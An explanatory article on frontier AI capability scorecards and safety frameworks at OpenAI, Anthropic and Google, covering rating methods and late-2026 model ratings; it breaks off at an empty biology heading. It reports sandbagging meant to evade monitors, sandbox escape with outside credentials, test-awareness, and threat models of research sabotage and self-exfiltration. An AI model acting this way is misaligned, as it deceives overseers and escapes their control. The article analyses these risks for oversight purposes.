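# Capability scorecards in frontier AI safety reports: what a model can do, what it cannot, and where it is heading

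## What is a capability scorecard?

A capability scorecard is the part of an AI developer's safety report that rates a model's dangerous abilities, one risk area at a time. One scorecard from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has just four lines, each with the name of a danger and a one-word rating on a scale from "Low" to "Critical". OpenAI used the word "scorecard" from 2023 to 2025. Other large developers publish equivalents under their own names, and the word also fits those.

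The scorecard depends on two other documents. A system card is the developer's report on a new model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model (some developers call it a model card, or split it into several documents). A safety framework is the developer's standing policy, which predates the model. It lists the risk areas, meaning the fields of possible severe harm that the developer rates separately. For each area, it describes one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry once it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The rating is the developer's decision about which thresholds a model has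 reached.

Developers most often rate a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They include AI research because a model that speeds up the development of better models could create new dangers faster than anyone can test for them. The bar for inclusion is high. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the scorecard leaves out much ordinary harm.

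A rating is a claim about what people could do with a model, or what the model could do by itself, outside a test. It differs from a benchmark score, which measures how well the model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 virology questions correctly scores 70%. A model might answer nearly every written question about a pathogen and still be of little use to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory, if the questions don't test the hands-on skill that the work requires. OpenAI therefore treats its automated tests as proxies for a threshold and bases the decision on a judgement of all the evidence.

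A rating does not measure overall risk either, because risk also depends on the safeguards around the model, who has access to it, and what similar models from other companies already make possible. A highly capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less danger than a weaker one that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI's current framework calls for one report on capabilities and another on safeguards and the remaining risk. Its first framework mixed the two, which led to many of the later changes.

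### From model cards to the 2023 grid

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, began the practice of publishing a standard document with a model. It proposed a short sheet listing the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its performance broken down by conditions such as the age, sex or skin type of the people it would be used on. One of the paper's worked examples was a system that detects smiles in photographs. Mitchell and her colleagues were concerned that a good average could hide bad results for one group, and that a buyer might use a model for something its makers had never tested.

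System cards kept the idea of a public document and widened its scope from the model to the product around it. By late 2023, OpenAI already listed them among its established safety processes. They lacked a fixed scale with consequences attached, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, supplied one. Aleksander Madry, who then led the four-person team responsible, told Axios that "we really need to have science" and that he hoped other companies would do something similar (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*).

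The framework set out a grid of four risk areas and four levels. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In shortened form, the definitions were these:

| Risk area | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole production process unaided |
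| Cybersecurity | Useful to attackers only for non-programming work such as translation | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Builds high-value exploits against well-defended targets unaided, or executes a full attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software unaided, or devises and executes new attacks from a bare goal |
| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
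| Model autonomy | Takes single steps on explicit instruction | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small project | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a real step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes the developer's security, or does AI research with no human help |

Some of these categories were broader than their names suggest. OpenAI tested for deception in the persuasion category and for AI research ability in the model autonomy category. It also conceded that the levels from Medium upwards were "speculative" and would change with further research. A rise in any single category was enough to trigger the framework's requirements, so a harmless result in hacking could not offset a dangerous one in biology.

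Each box was to receive two scores. For the score OpenAI called "pre-mitigation", testers would try to bring out the worst the model could do without safeguards, using specially written prompts and versions given extra training for the misuse in question. For the "post-mitigation" score, they would repeat the same tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI (2023) set rules based on these scores. A model that scored High or Critical before safeguards required tighter security to prevent theft. OpenAI could release a model to customers only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below after safeguards.

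If a new model could guide a biology undergraduate through making a weapon, its score before safeguards would be High. OpenAI would have to guard the model more closely but could continue developing it. It could not release the model until safeguards had brought the score after safeguards down to Medium. Restricting the model to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. OpenAI's management would make the final decision on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse it. In the framework, OpenAI also promised to forecast risks.

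The release rule depended on the second score, which had a weakness. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the later version, describes the old treatment of misuse as "deeply confused". A model with safeguards will usually refuse a dangerous question that a tester asks plainly, which lowers its score. But the model still has the ability, and a determined user can often get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal. OpenAI had promised to look for the worst case in this second round of tests too, but a low score could easily mean only that the testers hadn't tried hard enough to get round the refusals.

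### The o3-mini scorecard, line by line

The system card that OpenAI published with o3-mini in early 2025 shows how the grid worked in practice. O3-mini is a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Its scorecard consists of four ratings, with the rules on deployment and development printed beneath them. The card also covers topics outside the grid, including disallowed content, jailbreaks and hallucinations (confident false statements).

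OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for CBRN risk. By the 2023 definition, this meant the model could help an expert create a known threat. A High rating would have meant it could give meaningful help to someone who had taken only an introductory course.

The model scored Low on cybersecurity. An attacker could use it to translate or sort documents, but for little else that mattered. This is the strictest claim on the card, because a Low score required that the model be unable to meaningfully carry out the elements of an attack.

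The model scored Medium on persuasion, meaning it could write about as persuasively as an ordinary human author. This level mattered under the framework because a model could produce such text at almost no cost, and so do the work of a large, cheap and moderately skilled staff for a political campaign or a fraud.

o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for model autonomy, which OpenAI attributed to better coding and research engineering. It did not reach High because it still did poorly on tests of the real machine-learning research that self-improvement would require.

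OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium overall, the highest of its four area ratings. The framework had called for two ratings per area, but the published grid shows only one, and the accompanying text makes clear that it describes the model before safeguards. So o3-mini met the release rule of Medium or below without needing its safeguards. OpenAI did not face the harder case of a model that scored High and needed safeguards to bring it down.

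### What version 2 changed

OpenAI replaced the framework on 15 April 2025. According to its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "Preparedness Scorecard" became a "Capabilities Report", accompanied by a separate Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads both, and OpenAI promised to keep publishing findings with each major release.

Version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI explained that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is fair, because the 2023 rules let it develop and release models at either level. A model now counts as High if it significantly expands an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens a new one without precedent. The release rule also changed. OpenAI can now release a High model if it finds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without having to claim that they have turned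 it into a Medium one. This resolves the confusion over the second score, but it also removes a fixed level that outsiders could hold the company to. Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was more sensible but the new standard was very vague, because OpenAI had not specified how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI also changed the list of areas it tracks. It now tracks a capability only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry met these criteria, as did cybersecurity. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, partly because nobody can properly test for nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting. OpenAI also split up model autonomy. AI self-improvement became its own tracked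 area because OpenAI considered a hard-to-follow acceleration of AI progress a distinct danger that needed its own tests. The ability to survive and replicate without human help moved to the research list because OpenAI considered the threat too poorly worked out.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm, that many of the remedies would have to come from society at large, and that its usage policies already restricted political campaigning. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said more broadly in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Stein-Perlman accepted the removal, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected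 to it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he pointed out that persuasion might be the one harm that people cannot undo once it has begun, because the model would have persuaded the people who need to undo it. That is a good argument for keeping the Critical level of persuasion, but a much weaker one for keeping Medium, the level that OpenAI's models had reached.

Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the four-step scale. He conceded that Low and Medium might make no practical difference, and that any decent model would by then be at least Medium everywhere. But the scale had helped him think, and a clear chart had put everything in one place. He had rated an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical. In effect, he was complaining that two yes-or-no questions had replaced a graded scale, one about whether a model reached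 High and the other about whether it reached Critical.

The o3-mini card supports his point more strongly than his concession suggests. Only a few months earlier, OpenAI had rated a new model Low in cybersecurity, so the lower half of the scale still distinguished one area from another. On the version 2 scale, the same card would have no persuasion rating, and every remaining rating would be "below High". The ratings would not show that a model had reached Medium autonomy for the first time, which was the most informative thing on the card. Readers could still look for changes in the test results elsewhere in the system card, but they would have to interpret them without the developer's overall assessment. OpenAI lost nothing it needed for release decisions, but the change makes it harder to see that a model is approaching a threshold.

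Version 2 also changed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a smaller edit that has turned out to matter. In 2023 a model reached Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across "all software projects", which is close to an impossible standard. Version 2 requires such exploits in many well-defended critical systems. Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged, but the new wording is easier to satisfy, and OpenAI applied it in 2026.

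### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, OpenAI's models had also broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and that it "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite, which is a stronger word than OpenAI used.

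OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it linked to the version of April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. These changes of practice could be mistaken for the new version, as could the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) issued in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. That document leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as its "foundation".

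The timing is awkward for OpenAI, which wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The 2025 text sets no safeguards standard for a model at that level and only commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified one. OpenAI has since described stricter controls for Astra in its blog posts, so it has specified at least part of the standard outside the framework, after the model had arrived.

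## How does a developer decide on a rating?

Long before a developer has a model to rate, it describes how someone could cause a catastrophe, finds the steps at which people now fail, and defines a threshold that a model meets if it could get them past those steps. Once it has a model, it chooses tests that represent those steps, tries to bring out the model's best performance, and compares the results with those of humans and earlier models. Experts then judge what the results mean, and an internal body decides on the rating.

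Much of this account comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body and drew mainly on its own members' practices, so the report is a better guide to how developers say they work than to whether their methods are sound.

### From a path to harm to a decision

Developers start with threat modelling, in which they and outside specialists work out how a given harm could happen. They choose broad risk areas, then write detailed scenarios based on past attacks and on what they expect future models to be able to do. The scenarios need detail because similar harms can require different skills. Building a chemical weapon takes different skills from stealing one, so a developer that tests only whether its model can help someone build a weapon learns little about whether it can help someone steal one.

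Within a scenario, the developer looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which most would-be attackers fail, because help with those steps raises the chance of success the most. Suppose a plot has five independent steps, and an untrained person has a 90% chance of completing each of four of them but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth, the laboratory work. The chance of completing the whole plot is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. A model that raises the chance of completing the laboratory work to 90% brings the total to about 59%, while a model that makes one of the easy steps certain leaves it at about 0.7%.

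The developer then writes the threshold in words, before it knows what the model can do. Setting it in advance makes it harder for a company to relax the threshold once a profitable model has crossed it. A written description, unlike a test score, can cover models and tests that don't exist yet. But it is also vague, so someone must later decide whether a novice has received "meaningful" help or whether a target counts as "hardened".

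The developer then tests the model. In biology, it might give the model troubleshooting questions about virology experiments and compare the answers with those of trained professionals. In cybersecurity, it might use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. For AI research, it might set engineering tasks and score the model against expert solutions. Automated tests like these are quick but often miss part of what a model can do. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model, takes longer but comes closer to real conditions. So do human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

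The reliability of a test result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing power and extra training that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. Because refusals can hide what a model can do, developers keep versions for testing that rarely refuse, and sometimes train these versions further in the skill the developers are worried about. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the elicitation effort to the attacker in the scenario. A well-funded group might remove a model's safety training, while an amateur would try a jailbreak found online.

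Testers also have to work out why a model failed. A badly written prompt or a broken tool is easy to fix, and an attacker would fix it, so a failure with that cause does not reveal the model's limits. Even a real failure may not last, since users often find better methods within months of a release. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or giving a result an expiry date. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its ability, intentionally or not. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model could underperform strategically without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

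The developer then needs to compare the score with results from earlier models, to see how much the new one has changed, and with results from people, to understand what the score means. A human baseline depends heavily on who took part, how long they had, whether they could look things up and whether they had a reason to try hard. Comparing a model with hurried volunteers, for example, may make it look more expert than it is.

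Even with good baselines, developers have to decide what level of performance is too high, which the Frontier Model Forum calls one of the hardest parts of the work. In biology, they sometimes use PhD-level skill as the threshold. If novices using the model still perform well below that level on key technical tasks, developers conclude that those tasks are still a bottleneck. This assumes that danger begins only near expert level. Where direct evidence is limited, specialists rely on their own judgement and add a safety margin.

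The company makes the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads the report on capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with this group, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions go to either body. The Forum advises developers to separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, and to make clear who is accountable for acting on the results.

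### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three ways of combining tests into a case for or against a rating: relative assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulations.

In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with one it has already judged. It can conclude that the risk is acceptable if the new model is weaker in every area than a model that was safe without safeguards. If the new model is about as strong as one that was safe because of particular safeguards, the developer can reach the same conclusion as long as it applies similar safeguards again. Ordinary benchmarks are often enough for this comparison, so it takes the least work of the three kinds of assessment. It works best for a model well behind the leading ones.

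A relative assessment can't settle the rating of a model that is stronger than every earlier one, which is when the rating matters most. A modest improvement is no cause for alarm if the model is far below a threshold, because even a large measurement error wouldn't hide that it had crossed. But close to the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in dangerous ability. A new kind of skill, such as operating a computer, might not show up on the old benchmarks at all. And if a developer compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, a series of small, acceptable improvements can add up to a large one. Some developers guard against this by deciding in advance how much improvement, or how much time, can pass before they must test more thoroughly.

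In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests whether the model can do the step that currently stops people from carrying out a plot. If the plot requires that step and the model can't help anyone through it, the developer has a good argument that the risk is low, however well the model does on other tasks. If the model can help with every known bottleneck, the developer loses that argument but hasn't shown that the risk is high. It may then add precautionary safeguards or run a more realistic test.

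The argument fails if the experts chose the wrong step. The Forum gives the example of inventing new biological threats. A model might be poor at coming up with ideas and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Testers also usually study one model at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model to come up with ideas and another to carry them out. A model that fails a test now may also succeed later, when better tools are available.

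A threat simulation covers a large part of the scenario, so the developer doesn't have to guess which step is the bottleneck. In biology, novices might attempt a harmless version of the core laboratory steps in sequence, some with the model and some without, so that the developer can measure how much the model raises their success rate. The developer can also use the simulation to estimate the size of the risk and to check whether proposed safeguards would be adequate. But making the exercise safe also makes it less realistic, and the volunteers may not resemble real attackers. A simulation with few participants may also miss a real effect.

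In principle, a developer moves from relative assessment to bottleneck assessment to simulation as its model gets stronger, though in practice it may run them at the same time or in another order. In cybersecurity, a tester can safely let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but in biology, a tester can't let a novice finish making a real pathogen. Evidence in cybersecurity can therefore come much closer to the threshold, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows.

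### GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them "without human intervention". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack. The second condition is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ..." when given only a broad goal.

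OpenAI's earlier models had not reached this level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three models of that generation as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, is used here for comparison.

A developer can give a model a precautionary rating, which places it at a capability level because the developer can't rule that level out, even though it hasn't shown that the model has reached it. OpenAI did this with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. The announcement included no scores.

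The precautionary rating immediately led to many of the consequences of a Critical rating, before OpenAI gave one. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, having previously required it only for certain training and evaluation work. It estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary", but it already required its strictest security for work involving the model.

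By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it described four pieces of evidence, two of them from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting its own code to run, while producing far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws during this test.

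The other two pieces came from expert-led assessments. In a hardened browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and linked them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack broke out of the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

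Some of these results support the rating much more than others. The perfect score on ExploitBench can't meet the exploit condition by itself, because the flaws were already known. The V8 test makes it less likely that Astra was relying on memory, and it also works as a relative assessment, placing Astra well above a model rated High. The browser and operating system results are the strongest evidence, because Astra found unknown flaws in well-defended systems and turned them into working attacks, which is almost exactly what the threshold describes.

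OpenAI had to use judgement in applying two terms, "many" and "without human intervention". Its announcement describes success against one browser, one operating system and V8, and OpenAI had to decide that this was enough to expect similar success elsewhere. On human intervention, OpenAI explained the rating by writing that Astra could do this work "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker standard, because a model could meet it even if a person guided some of the steps. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how much the experts contributed to the attacks in the assessments they led.

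Later evidence supports the decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The test is relevant to the attack condition, about which OpenAI had published less, and shows a clear gap between a model rated Critical and one rated High.

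In both announcements, OpenAI wrote "we" without naming the person or body that decided on the rating. Its general procedures suggest that the Safety Advisory Group took part, but the announcements don't confirm this or record whether anyone disagreed. This matters because, in its 1 September post, OpenAI both raised the rating to Critical and found that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Readers can examine some of the evidence for each decision but can't tell whether the same people made both.

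### AI self-improvement in GPT-6.2

Ten weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released two models on the same day and gave them different ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra is its most capable model for difficult projects, while *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol as the efficient choice for everyday work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

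OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the High threshold at the point where a model helps OpenAI's own research as much as giving each researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. No test can measure that directly, so OpenAI used five tests that stand in for parts of such an engineer's job. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them in his review of the card.

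| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy |
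| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained language model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition and predict examples it has not seen |

Each initial-stage test covers one self-contained engineering task. In the secondary-stage tests, the model must improve a training process or its product, and it is scored on the whole attempt. A model could be good at finding bugs in other people's experiments and still have no useful ideas for its own, so the secondary-stage tests are better evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold.

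Of the five results, Mowshowitz singled out NanoGPT, which he called "a huge jump" and took as a sign of how quickly a model can go from being little help with a task to being very helpful. Astra and Sol differed substantially on a number of tests, but only very slightly on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. General ability on that scale therefore does little to explain why the two models received different ratings, and the case for rating them differently has to rest on skills closer to research.

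To reach a rating, OpenAI had to infer a model's value as an assistant from its results on five bounded tasks. A good research engineer also decides which experiments are worth running, notices when a result looks wrong and keeps a large project going for weeks. Someone has to judge whether a model that trains small language models quickly can do enough of this to meet the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the tests gave an incomplete picture by themselves but were good enough when combined with a general impression from using the models inside the company. That impression is valuable evidence, but outsiders can't reproduce it. OpenAI could also look at whether its research as a whole had sped up, which is closer to what the threshold describes but much harder to attribute to one model.

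The tests also cover only part of the danger that OpenAI describes. Its threat modelling for self-improvement includes a model that corrupts research by altering test results, supplying bad training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary enough to pass human review, and then weaken the safety of later models. The threat modelling also includes a research agent that obtains credentials or a copy of a model and runs without permission. Both threats require concealment as well as research skill, and the five tests measure only research skill. That limit is defensible if the aim is to decide when a model becomes useful enough in research for sabotage to matter. But a model just below High could still do damage if OpenAI gave it access to important experiments.

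The two ratings also required different evidence. OpenAI needed to show that Astra could do certain things, and a success is good evidence of that. It needed to show that Sol fell short, so weak elicitation could have made Sol's rating too low. A rating also applies only to a particular version of a model, even if other versions are sold under the same name. About a week after the launch, OpenAI put a further version of GPT-6.2 into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version also reached High in self-improvement.

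### Could the same scores have supported another rating?

The main objection to this process is that developers word their thresholds so loosely that the same scores could justify either of two ratings. If so, the tests would make the decision look rigorous even though the company could have chosen either rating.

For Astra in cybersecurity, the objection was correct on 7 August, and OpenAI more or less conceded it by writing that it could not rule Critical out. The early results were compatible with both High and Critical. OpenAI acted as though Astra were Critical while it collected more evidence, which is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold as long as the developer really does accept the burdens of the higher rating.

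By September the objection had become much weaker. To keep Astra at High, OpenAI would have had to argue that its targets did not amount to "many" systems, or that the experts' part in the work counted as human intervention. Neither argument is absurd, and a company determined to avoid the higher rating might have tried them. But the wording limited what could count as evidence. A perfect score on known flaws would not have been enough, while working attacks using unknown flaws in a hardened browser would have been hard to dismiss. OpenAI also interpreted the ambiguous words in a way that delayed and restricted its product, though a reputation for dangerous power can also help sell a model.

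The objection is stronger for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models at the same time and under the same framework, so a change in the standard between releases can't explain the difference between them. The tests can show which model is the better researcher, but not where on the scale a model becomes equivalent to a mid-career engineer. OpenAI could have drawn that line above Astra or below Sol without contradicting the threshold's wording. Mowshowitz seems to have recognised this discretion, because he praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High "rather than dodging".

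It would be better for a developer to publish in advance which results would lead it to each rating, and to explain any later departure, than to have a certain score on a benchmark such as NanoGPT automatically mean High. If OpenAI had tied its Critical rating to ExploitBench, it would have been relying on a test whose answers the model might already have seen, and it would have had to replace the rule just when it needed it. The Frontier Model Forum already suggests that assessment reports explain how the developer chose its cut-offs and why a given performance does or does not remove a bottleneck. For self-improvement, the report would have to explain why speeding up a training run does or does not show that the model would be a useful colleague, since that inference requires the most judgement.

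## What do the scorecards of late 2026 say, and can they be compared?

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Eight days earlier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's upper threshold for hacking. The two companies' thresholds describe different abilities, so these results don't show that OpenAI's model was much more dangerous. The research organisation Epoch AI also found GPT-6.2 Astra "neck and neck" in general capability with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz, and Fable is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards.

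The table shows the ratings that three leading developers gave to models they announced that autumn. "Precautionary" again marks a level that the developer could not rule out.

| Model and date | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research | Loss of control or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) | High: reached | Critical: reached | High: reached | Not rated |
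| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) | CB-2: not reached | Tier 2: not reached | Not reached by this model; reached by the company on 10 November, on expected progress | No capability level; Anthropic judges the risk "low" |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind, 30 September 2026) | Precautionary: may be approaching Uplift Level 1 | Precautionary: may be approaching Uplift Level 1 | Not among the levels Google named as possibly close | Precautionary: may be approaching the tracked level for stealth |

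Google conceded less in its precautionary entries than OpenAI did in August. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, whereas Google's safety report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says the company could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" three of its levels. That wording leaves open how far Argon is from reaching them.

Other developers publish cards too. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all from July to September 2026. These developers' policies fit the table's columns less well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control, and relied on benchmark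 scores much more than most. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. A developer without a framework can report test scores but has no thresholds of its own to rate them against.

### Three scales in their makers' terms

OpenAI uses the two levels of its 2025 framework, High and Critical, in every area. Anthropic gives each area its own thresholds. In biology and chemistry, CB-1 covers help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Its upper cyber threshold is Tier 2, and another threshold covers AI research.

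Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "critical capability levels". It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. In an April 2026 note on its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, to catch significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. Google's list of areas includes harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped.

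In cybersecurity, the same model can rank differently on these scales. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level through its exploits alone, while Anthropic's Tier 2 requires the ability to run a whole campaign. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the Tier 2 requirement that a model "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Adaptive persistence means staying inside a victim's network while the defenders try to remove the intruder. A model that wrote excellent exploits but failed partway through a long intrusion could be Critical at OpenAI and below Tier 2 at Anthropic.

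Mythos 5.2 may be such a model. It almost matched GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in another of Anthropic's tests. Those results concern known flaws, so they could not show that the model meets OpenAI's exploit condition. More relevant evidence comes from an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searching Firefox for bugs. But finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, so his report doesn't show what rating OpenAI would have given the model either.

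Google's first cyber level is different again, because it concerns significant help to people planning high-impact attacks. The model doesn't have to run the attack or even write the exploit, as long as it makes the attackers much more effective. Google's "Level 1" and Anthropic's "Tier 2" are therefore not on the same scale.

The AI research column mixes two measures. OpenAI compares a model with a mid-career research engineer who assists each of its researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold is based on a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A model could be as useful as a good engineer without doubling that pace, because research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run. So OpenAI's "reached" and Anthropic's "not reached" don't show which model is better at AI research.

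Anthropic's own position is hard to classify. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it said that the company itself had met it, a decision that a reader of the card alone would have missed. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic's policy applies when it either observes or expects the acceleration, and it said that it was relying on expected progress. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 itself should have been judged to meet the threshold, because METR had just estimated a nearly twofold acceleration inside Anthropic.

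The entries in the last column are the least comparable. Google's stealth level describes a model's ability to evade human oversight, while Anthropic's "low" describes a risk, which also depends on how the model tends to behave and on the controls around it. Ability and risk can move in opposite directions. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities than its predecessors. Yet when Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weak sandbox with tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

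That fall is encouraging, but Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear outside a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models described the risk as "low rather than very low", so the company's scale has at least one step below the current rating. OpenAI also publishes alignment tests, but its entry in the table is "not rated" because its framework sets no threshold for misalignment.

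### The same comparison in biology

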